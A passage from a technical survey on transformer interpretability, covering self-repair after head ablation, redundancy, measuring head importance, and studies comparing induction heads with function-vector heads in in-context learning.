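The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, so they don't show how the heads work together. The interaction between the heads does show this. It is the damage from removing both heads minus the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, and it is positive when either head can replace the other. GPT-2 small's 144 heads also have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets, which is too many to test, so researchers can only estimate Shapley values from a sample of them.

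An OR gate also explains why ACDC found only one of the two interchangeable heads in the toy model described earlier, and why the importance score found neither. Subnetwork probing also kept one of them, along with several components that did nothing. A circuit with only one of the heads would reproduce the model's answer perfectly but leave out half of the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts. They expect redundancy more often in studies of narrow tasks, because two heads that behave differently on most text may be interchangeable on one type of sentence.

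### Backup name movers

The best-known case of self-repair comes from the naming task. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any copies of them, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching with the three heads knocked out and found other heads writing the answer. They called the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers".

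The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four closely resemble name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Another mostly copies the first "John", and the last seems to copy the subject of each clause. The label "backup" therefore describes their behavior better after the knockout than before it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout on their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the interaction was positive, as in the OR gate.

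A rise in the backups' contribution doesn't prove that they preserve the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response matters. This loss is only about half of the 1.11 by which their contribution had risen, probably because other components compensated in turn.

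### Compensation for whole attention layers

Wang and colleagues suspected that this behaviour is caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards a model for working with parts missing. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

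They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and left the answer for the model to complete (for example, which sport Honus Wagner played). They ablated entire attention layers instead of single heads, replacing each layer's output at the last token with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They then measured the change in the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later components.

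Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that had contributed 1.0 would therefore lower the logit by about 0.3. The relationship between a layer's direct effect and the compensation was clearest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

The compensation came from two sources. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less when the attention layer was no longer raising it. In this second case, which the researchers call a reduction in erasure, no component takes over the missing layer's function. The attention layers' response mattered more after early ablations, while almost all the compensation for layer 23 came from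 the MLPs.

### Self-repair of single heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

In the example from the first section, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. If a helpful head has negative self-repair, removing it made later components work worse, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

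In one study, researchers replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B, an open model, with its output on unrelated text, and measured the results on 1 million tokens of the model's training data. They also tested other model families. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so many of their comparisons used the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, which is called self-repair, but on average this didn't fully restore the lost effect.

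The amount of self-repair behind these averages varies widely between heads and tokens. In Pythia-410M, heads 20.6 and 22.11 show self-repair on average, but on some tokens the repair exceeds the original effect and the prediction improves without the head. Head 20.14 has substantial direct effects, but they have no clear relationship with the change in the logit when the head is removed. A single figure such as "late heads are 70% repaired" would therefore be wrong for most heads and most tokens.

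#### Normalisation

Some of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although this model runs attention and MLPs in parallel, so no later component could respond. The cause was the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. If removing a last-layer head changes $S$ to $S'$, then

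$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce about as much repair as in the example above.

Removing a head that strongly favours the right token usually shrinks the residual stream, because such a head tends to write in the same direction as other components. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, normalisation amplified the existing logits on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on another text, on 99% with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation.

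Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because extreme values made the plain average meaningless, and they call the figure a rough indication. They also say that normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later components restore only part of the direct effect, normalisation's share of the repair would exceed 30%.

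#### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLPs' response back to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this loss of the neuron's opposing effect anti-erasure.

A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. However, the most helpful neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. The effects of many other neurons rose or fell slightly, and these changes largely cancelled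 out.

### Removing four heads together

Ablating one head at a time can understate a head's importance even when no other component responds to its removal. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small, 51-million-parameter model on children's stories, some of which included a memory test. In each test, a secret code appeared in the text, followed by other material and then a request for the code. Xu identified four heads in the first layer that attended back to the code, and set their outputs to zero separately and together.

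| Heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.843 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| 0.14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| 0.15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 | −0.004 |

Removing the four heads together caused a drop 1.9 times as large as the sum of the four separate drops, which is 0.366. General damage to the model doesn't explain this, because removing the four control heads raised the loss on ordinary text almost as much (from 1.71 to 1.80, compared with 1.82 for the original four) without lowering accuracy on the memory test.

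The four heads are in the same layer, so removing one cannot change the output of the others. Later components might still compensate, but a simpler explanation is that each head adds some evidence for the right code. The right code could then lose part of its lead and remain the model's first choice, and accuracy would fall sharply only when the lead was gone. The heads' effects on the logits could therefore be close to additive. Repeating the test with the logit difference would help to settle this. Xu also concludes that no single head is sufficient, but removing one head at a time tests whether each is necessary. Testing sufficiency would require keeping one head and removing the other three.

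The amount of redundancy also depends on chance in training. Xu trained the model six times with different random seeds. In a second run, the model relied on heads in the last two layers for the task, as well as the same four heads in the first layer. Removing either group roughly halved the accuracy, from 0.526 to 0.273 or 0.251. In the first run, removing the heads in the last two layers had almost no effect.

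Groups of induction heads give mixed results too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing the five strongest induction heads with removing a larger "community" of heads that includes them. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, removing the five destroyed less than 5% of the model's gain from repeated text, which suggests strong compensation. In four other models, removing the five heads alone had a substantial effect. That effect plus the effect of removing the rest of the community was well above the effect of removing the whole community, a negative interaction like the one in the AND gate. Induction heads are evidently self-repaired in some models, contrary to Rushing and Nanda's impression.

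### Why models compensate

A trained model never loses a head in normal use, so self-repair seems to waste capacity. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor models that can compensate, but nobody has tested this.

Rushing and Nanda offer another speculative account, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft prediction, and many components act to reduce its remaining errors. The first head able to copy a name does so and signals that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead. In support, they found that the backup name movers began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They also found that adding three times the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to its input reduced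 the head's direct effect. The hypothesis fits poorly with circuits whose heads have to work in a fixed order, as the S-inhibition heads do.

They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the components that compensate for a removed signal also respond to that signal in the intact model, and that ablation only exposes this response.

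Their main task was to judge statements as true or false. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of deleting that signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right answer:

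$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

For a component with $\text{own}_r=0.2$ and $\gamma_r=-0.6$, the contribution is −0.4 in the intact model and 0.2 when $\lambda=0$. The component was already responding to the signal in the intact model, but a researcher who measured the gain of 0.6 after ablation might conclude that it had been dormant.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. In the GPT-2 small naming circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

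The idea also explains some of the noise in ablation results. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda=-4$ for the true statement, which reverses and exaggerates the signal. For the false statement it corresponds to $\lambda=4$, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove.

This is good evidence that compensation is often gradual, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups, because a component with $\text{own}_r=0.6$ and $\gamma_r=-0.6$ follows the same rule and contributes nothing in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues also studied mainly one task and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. The type of ablation may explain the difference,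 because swapping in the value from a similar statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

Components often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families. The effect develops during pretraining, and a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the previous layer's output. Removing a layer would therefore also remove some of the next layer's opposition to it. But GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't be the general cause of self-repair.

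#### Compensation and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each mechanism contributes on the naming task. They start with the direct contribution $D$ of the removed heads and account for the harm $H$ that reaches the output:

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

Here $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, in which certain heads lower the logit of a name the model already favours. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to a total repair of 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from reduced suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

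Six Pythia models were compared after the removal of heads that contributed 0.5 logits in total. The model with 410 million parameters made up for the whole loss and ended up slightly better than before. In the model with 12 billion parameters, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. One reason is that the smaller model normally suppresses the answer by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so it can recover more by reducing that suppression.

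Larger models don't always compensate less for a removed head, as the induction heads in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large show. If the amount of compensation depends on the model and the task, two heads with the same ablation score in different models may have contributed very different amounts to the output.

### What should count as importance

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The head is arguably important because the intact model uses it, and researchers want to explain the intact model. Ablation also puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training, so the repair may be a side effect of the experiment. The argument for calling the head unimportant is that removing it doesn't change the model's answer, which is the relevant fact for someone who wants to delete the head or to stop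 a behaviour by removing it.

McGrath and colleagues suggest drawing on the theory of actual causality, which deals with similar puzzles. In a standard example, two people throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, and the second would have broken it a moment later. The first throw was the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. One way to reach this verdict is to remove the first throw while holding fixed the fact that the second stone hit nothing.

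Holding a backup head at its intact output while ablating another head reveals the ablated head's importance if the backup was inactive in the intact model. This doesn't work for an OR gate, where both heads are active and either is enough to produce the output, so the two heads must be ablated together. Similarly, if two stones hit a bottle at the same time and either would break it, only removing both throws saves the bottle.

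Rushing and Nanda consider repair a fairly minor problem for circuit discovery. A researcher only has to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. Partial repair is unlikely to hide those heads, though it could change the decision for borderline ones. This argument doesn't apply to importance rankings, which depend on the sizes of the effects, or to cases such as the name movers, where the repair is nearly complete.

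### Measuring importance despite compensation

The remedy that takes the least compute is to use direct effects, which a researcher can calculate for every head from one ordinary run. Self-repair does not affect these measurements, but they exclude whatever a head does through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so this measure would make those layers look useless.

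Another option is to ablate a head while freezing later components at their intact outputs. *HydraHead* (2026) isolates a head's direct effect by freezing all later attention outputs and letting the MLPs recompute. Path patching gives finer control by leaving chosen connections open. However, freezing combines outputs that might never occur together and blocks any real effect the head has through the frozen components. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation scale, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which can change that scale the most.

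Joint ablation tests redundancy directly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can't always narrow the search. For example, suppose a model's output is $\max(s,b)$, with $s=2$ and $b=1$, and a third component $n=1$ has no effect. In the intact model, $b$ and $n$ have the same value, and both have zero slope and zero ablation effect, but once $s$ is removed, the output depends entirely on $b$.

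Their solution is to remove a known set of heads $K$ and look for heads whose ablation effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed after }K)-\mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed alone})$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output. Testing the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small takes 284 evaluations, compared with thousands for all pairs. With the three name movers as $K$, the score identified the documented backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based only on the intact model. Neuron Shapley, an earlier method, averages a component's effect over many combinations of removals, so it doesn't show which removal makes a particular backup matter.

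The method's main limitation is that the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. It also works less well outside the naming circuit. Across twelve tests involving several kinds of heads, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head actually carried out.

Large joint ablations also need good controls, which may not exist. In Pythia-2.8B, the community of heads in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* includes 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of the gain from repetition, compared with 2.9% for an equally large set of other heads. But the community includes more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so no separate set can have the same number of heads in every layer. Removing the closest layer-matched control, which shared 222 heads with the community, destroyed 90.5% of the gain.

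## Which heads in-context learning depends on

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, so their argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models rested on timing and on resemblance to small models. Later researchers ablated heads in larger models. Most scored every head, ablated the highest-scoring ones, and checked whether this did more damage than ablating the same number of random heads.

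Studies of which heads in-context learning depends on seem to conflict, partly because they use the term in two ways. Some use it to mean few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new question correctly after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead measure how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th, which later researchers call the token-loss difference.

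### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They scored each head for prefix matching on repeated random tokens. Some heads in Llama-3-8B scored as high as 0.98, but only about 3% reached 0.3. They then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 1% or 3% of heads with their averages over ordinary English text, and did the same to random heads from the same layers for comparison.

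Some of their tasks used abstract patterns with meaningless labels. In one, alternating letters such as "X H X H" were labeled "Foo" and random letters were labeled "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The word-pair examples never reused a word from the question, so the model couldn't find the answer by matching identical words. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, or twenty for the task with four labels.

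| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Llama-3-8B* | | | | | |
| Alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| *InternLM2-20B* | | | | | |
| Alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
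| Word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing about ten high-scoring heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its performance on the alternating-letters task by 31.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for random heads. The effect was usually smaller in InternLM2-20B, but removing high-scoring heads did more damage than removing random ones in every comparison.

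Crosbie and Shutova also tested the models on language tasks such as judging sentiment, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of this improvement, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. On sentiment, the model did worse with ten examples than with none. But on hate-speech detection, removing the high-scoring heads from Llama-3-8B made no more difference than removing random ones.

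Crosbie and Shutova tested whether these heads matter because of their induction behaviour by blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy on the alternating letters to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% from removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually harmed performance more than removal did, possibly because a head's attention weights must still sum to one, so a blocked head copies from the wrong positions and adds misleading information, which Li and Janson would call spoofing.

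This is good evidence that the heads need to attend to those positions, but it doesn't show that they only match and copy. The prompt ends with a colon, and a label follows every earlier colon, so blocking the induction pattern also stops the heads from reading the labels. A head that used the labels to infer the task would fail too.

### Heads that encode the task

In 2023, two groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel described another mechanism for few-shot learning. A function vector encodes the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Researchers can build one from the average outputs of certain heads. When they add it to the residual stream, the model often performs the task without useful examples. For instance, a function vector for antonyms can make a model answer "down" when given "up".

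Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads. They used Todd and colleagues' scoring method, which works as follows for antonyms:

1. Run the model on many prompts such as "hot: cold, big: small, up:" and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples to get "hot: small, big: cold, up:", which no longer demonstrates the task.
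3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "down" rises.

For a head $h$ and a task $t$, the function-vector score is

$$\mathrm{FV}_h=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\Bigl[P\bigl(y\mid\tilde p,\;\mathrm{head}_h:=\bar h_t\bigr)-P(y\mid\tilde p)\Bigr]$$

where $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer and $\bar h_t$ is the head's average output on unshuffled prompts. If inserting the average raises the probability of "down" from 2% to 5%, the score on that prompt is 0.03. Yin and Steinhardt used 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples, and averaged the scores over many tasks.

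This is denoising activation patching, but with an average output instead of the output from a single prompt. Denoising tests whether a head's output is sufficient, not whether the model needs it.

As a check, Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads by this score and inserted the sum into runs on shuffled prompts. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most of their models, though not in Pythia-2.8B.

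An induction score measures where a head attends in a sequence of random tokens. A function-vector score has an advantage in predicting which heads matter for few-shot accuracy, because it measures a head's effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the effect of ablating them on 19 others.

### Separating the two types

Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave each head an induction score and a function-vector score, and counted the top 2% on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads. In seven models, no head belonged to both groups. In the other five, 5–15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. The function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than the induction heads.

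A head's induction and function-vector scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes many function-vector heads. If few-shot accuracy then falls, the loss of either type could be responsible.

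To separate the effects of the two head types, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and kept the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They tried removing between 1% and 20% of all heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average over the tasks.

Without the exclusions, removing either type lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads lowered it most. With the exclusions, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The gap widened with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two types had similar effects. But that model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is about one head, and its function-vector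 scores were very low.

The result means that larger models can do without most of their induction heads on these tasks as long as they keep their best function-vector heads. It concerns whether heads are needed "given the rest of the model", as Michel and colleagues put it. In the reverse test, the top induction heads can't fully replace the function-vector heads. The exclusion also leaves out heads that score highly on both measures, so the experiment can't show how much of those heads' contribution comes from induction.

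Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the effects attributed to induction heads in earlier ablations came from heads that also score highly for function vectors. This could explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, since they selected heads by prefix matching alone. The attention-blocking experiment doesn't rule out this explanation. In three Pythia models, Wang (2026, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*) studied heads that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples. The heads that supported the right answer directed 34–52% of their attention to those labels, so blocking access to the labels would probably disable them too. However, Yin and Steinhardt didn't test Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, so pure induction heads may matter more in those models.

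Wang also found that removing a group of heads can hide large effects that cancel out. On one task in Pythia-410M, removing eight supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Removing six opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing all fourteen barely changed it. This cancellation is less of a problem for Yin and Steinhardt, because their score favours heads that raise the right answer's probability.

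### What the loss-based measure rewards

The ranking changed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 ordinary texts. In the smallest models, removing either type of head had little more effect than removing random heads. In models with 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

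Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three 36-layer models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer. The "grown" model began with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly copying a block of four layers, after which the copies trained separately. The "looped" model had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect in reducing the token-loss difference. The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads for both measures than the ordinary model did, at least when Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the heads.

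As position in the text increased, the damage from removing 9% of the heads soon levelled off for function-vector heads but kept growing for induction heads. This makes sense because induction heads look for earlier occurrences, and a longer text contains more of them. In the grown and looped models, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads were more important at all but the first few tokens of the 4,096-token texts.

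Removing function-vector heads raises the loss more in the ordinary model, but removing induction heads has the larger effect on the token-loss difference. This can happen because the token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position in the text from the loss at another, so a removal that raises both losses equally leaves it unchanged. The measure therefore gives more weight to heads whose contribution grows along the text, even when other heads contribute more at every position.

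The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. Kapl and colleagues' models got better at few-shot tasks as training continued, but their token-loss difference shrank because they improved more at predicting early tokens than later ones. Someone tracking only the loss-based measure might have concluded that in-context learning was getting worse.

Kapl and colleagues' few-shot and loss experiments are not perfectly comparable. In the few-shot test, they ablated heads only at the last position of the prompt and at each position the model generated afterwards, while in the loss test they ablated heads at every position. The few-shot test therefore left intact any work that induction heads do while the model reads the examples, so it may understate their importance. Kapl and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at this size, so some differences between models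 could be due to chance.

### When the answer is already in the prompt

Few-shot tasks also differ in how much copying they require. In an extractive task, such as picking the first word of a list, the answer appears in the prompt, while in an abstractive task, such as naming a country's capital, the model must supply it. Induction heads should be more useful for extractive tasks, and a study of recall order supports this.

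Bajaj and colleagues adapted an experiment from research on human memory, in which people recall a list of words in any order. They gave eight models, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word repeated from the middle of the list. They measured the probability of every other listed word as the next token and averaged over 5,000 random orders to cancel out associations between words. After recalling one word, people tend to recall words from either side of it in the list. Most of the models instead favoured the word that had come immediately after the repeated word, as an induction head would.

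Removing the heads with the highest induction scores weakened this preference. In the base version of Gemma-2-9b, removing 30 induction heads lowered the following word's probability from 7.1% to 0.2%, while removing 30 random heads lowered it to 2.2%. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, that probability was 1.4% with 100 induction heads removed and 6.9% with 100 random heads removed. Removing random heads often strengthened the preference, perhaps because some other heads normally work against copying. Bajaj and colleagues chose the random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score, so the comparison is between high-scoring and low-scoring heads.

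They also gave Llama and Qwen models a few-shot version of the task. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and then a final list for the model to copy. With all its heads, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B followed a recalled letter with the correct next one 98% of the time. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 28%, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 90%. The comparison was less informative with 100 heads removed. The Llama model did badly in both conditions (12% and 21%), and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B did better without its induction heads (25%) than without random ones (0%).

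Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 for the heads of the base Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher. The two groups used different test sequences, but the gap is large enough that they may also have selected quite different heads.

Even so, the recall results suggest that induction heads can matter for few-shot accuracy when the model has to copy its answer from the prompt. This may also help explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. Their labels, such as "Foo" and "Bar", always appeared in the examples, so the last step was to copy the right one. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, however, required an answer that wasn't in the prompt.

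These studies support Olsson and colleagues' description of induction heads. Much larger models also have heads that match and copy, and removing them damages the abilities that this behaviour would support. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning is plausible for the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues used, but the evidence is against it for few-shot accuracy on tasks that need more than copying. The disagreement arose largely because readers mistook a result about loss for one about few-shot accuracy.

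### Whether one type develops from the other

Models might need induction heads to learn how to form function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints of each of their seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No function-vector heads became induction heads.

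Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, which suggests that induction was useful at first. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so they can't all have started as induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because they would divide their attention among more kinds of position. The ablation results count against this explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage.

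The grown model gives a partial check, because Kapl and colleagues could trace each head back through the copied layers. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads that were already good at induction when the model had four layers. Half of its twelve strongest function-vector heads came from two other heads. Those other two may still have gone through an induction phase, but most function-vector heads didn't come from the strongest early induction heads.

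Ablating heads in a finished model can't show whether induction heads were necessary earlier in training, so researchers have to change the training itself. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same data. For one model, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen earlier in the text. This covered 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the reward for copying. A control model with the same number of tokens ignored at random learned to copy normally, so the reduced training signal doesn't explain the results.

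| | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heads that exceeded 0.8 for prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Picking the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Average over 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, with the right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model was much worse at copying but about as good at abstractive tasks, and better at them when the answer didn't appear among the examples. It still developed function-vector heads, and they still mattered for these tasks. Its token-loss difference never improved suddenly and got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only at positions where copying wouldn't help, the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Much of the jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore probably reflects the ability to copy.

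Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction by adding short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy, to the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This increased induction-head activity but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance. In tests similar to those used for function vectors, the best 1-billion-parameter model was the one trained only on natural text. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still did more harm than removing random heads, but the relative harm was greatest in the models trained only on natural text, so a model can have stronger induction heads and depend on them less.

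These results count against the idea that few-shot learning requires the usual sudden formation of strong induction heads. A weaker version of the defence could still hold, because Şahin and colleagues reduced copying without eliminating it. Their stricter variant, which also ignored the loss on near-repetitions, cut accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89% relative to ordinary training. Its average on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the examples did not include the right answer. That might mean some induction is necessary, but the variant ignored more than half of the training tokens, including many that had nothing to do with copying. Function-vector heads may also develop from induction heads often in ordinary training, even if models can form them in other ways.

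## Whether a head has one job

A label such as "induction head" implies that a head does much the same thing on most texts. A single importance score implies something similar, because it averages the head's effect over many texts. Both can mislead if the head does several unrelated things.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the strongest case for a head with one main job. In the naming task it is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on ordinary text and concluded that this is one instance of copy suppression, a more general and useful behaviour.

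### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Given the text "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, partly because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the naming task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and suppresses it.

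The head also suppresses the expected token in repeated random sequences, like the anti-copying heads in Olsson and colleagues' study. No other head in GPT-2 small scored as high on either test. Someone who studied only these two tasks might have given the head two labels for what seems to be one function.

McDougall and colleagues first tested this account on the weights. They applied the head's OV circuit to every token in the vocabulary, as if the head were attending to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. For the QK circuit, they used a query that represents a prediction of a token and keys that represent tokens in the text. The matching token got the highest attention score for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token in the text instead of a prediction, so the head doesn't simply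 attend to repeated words.

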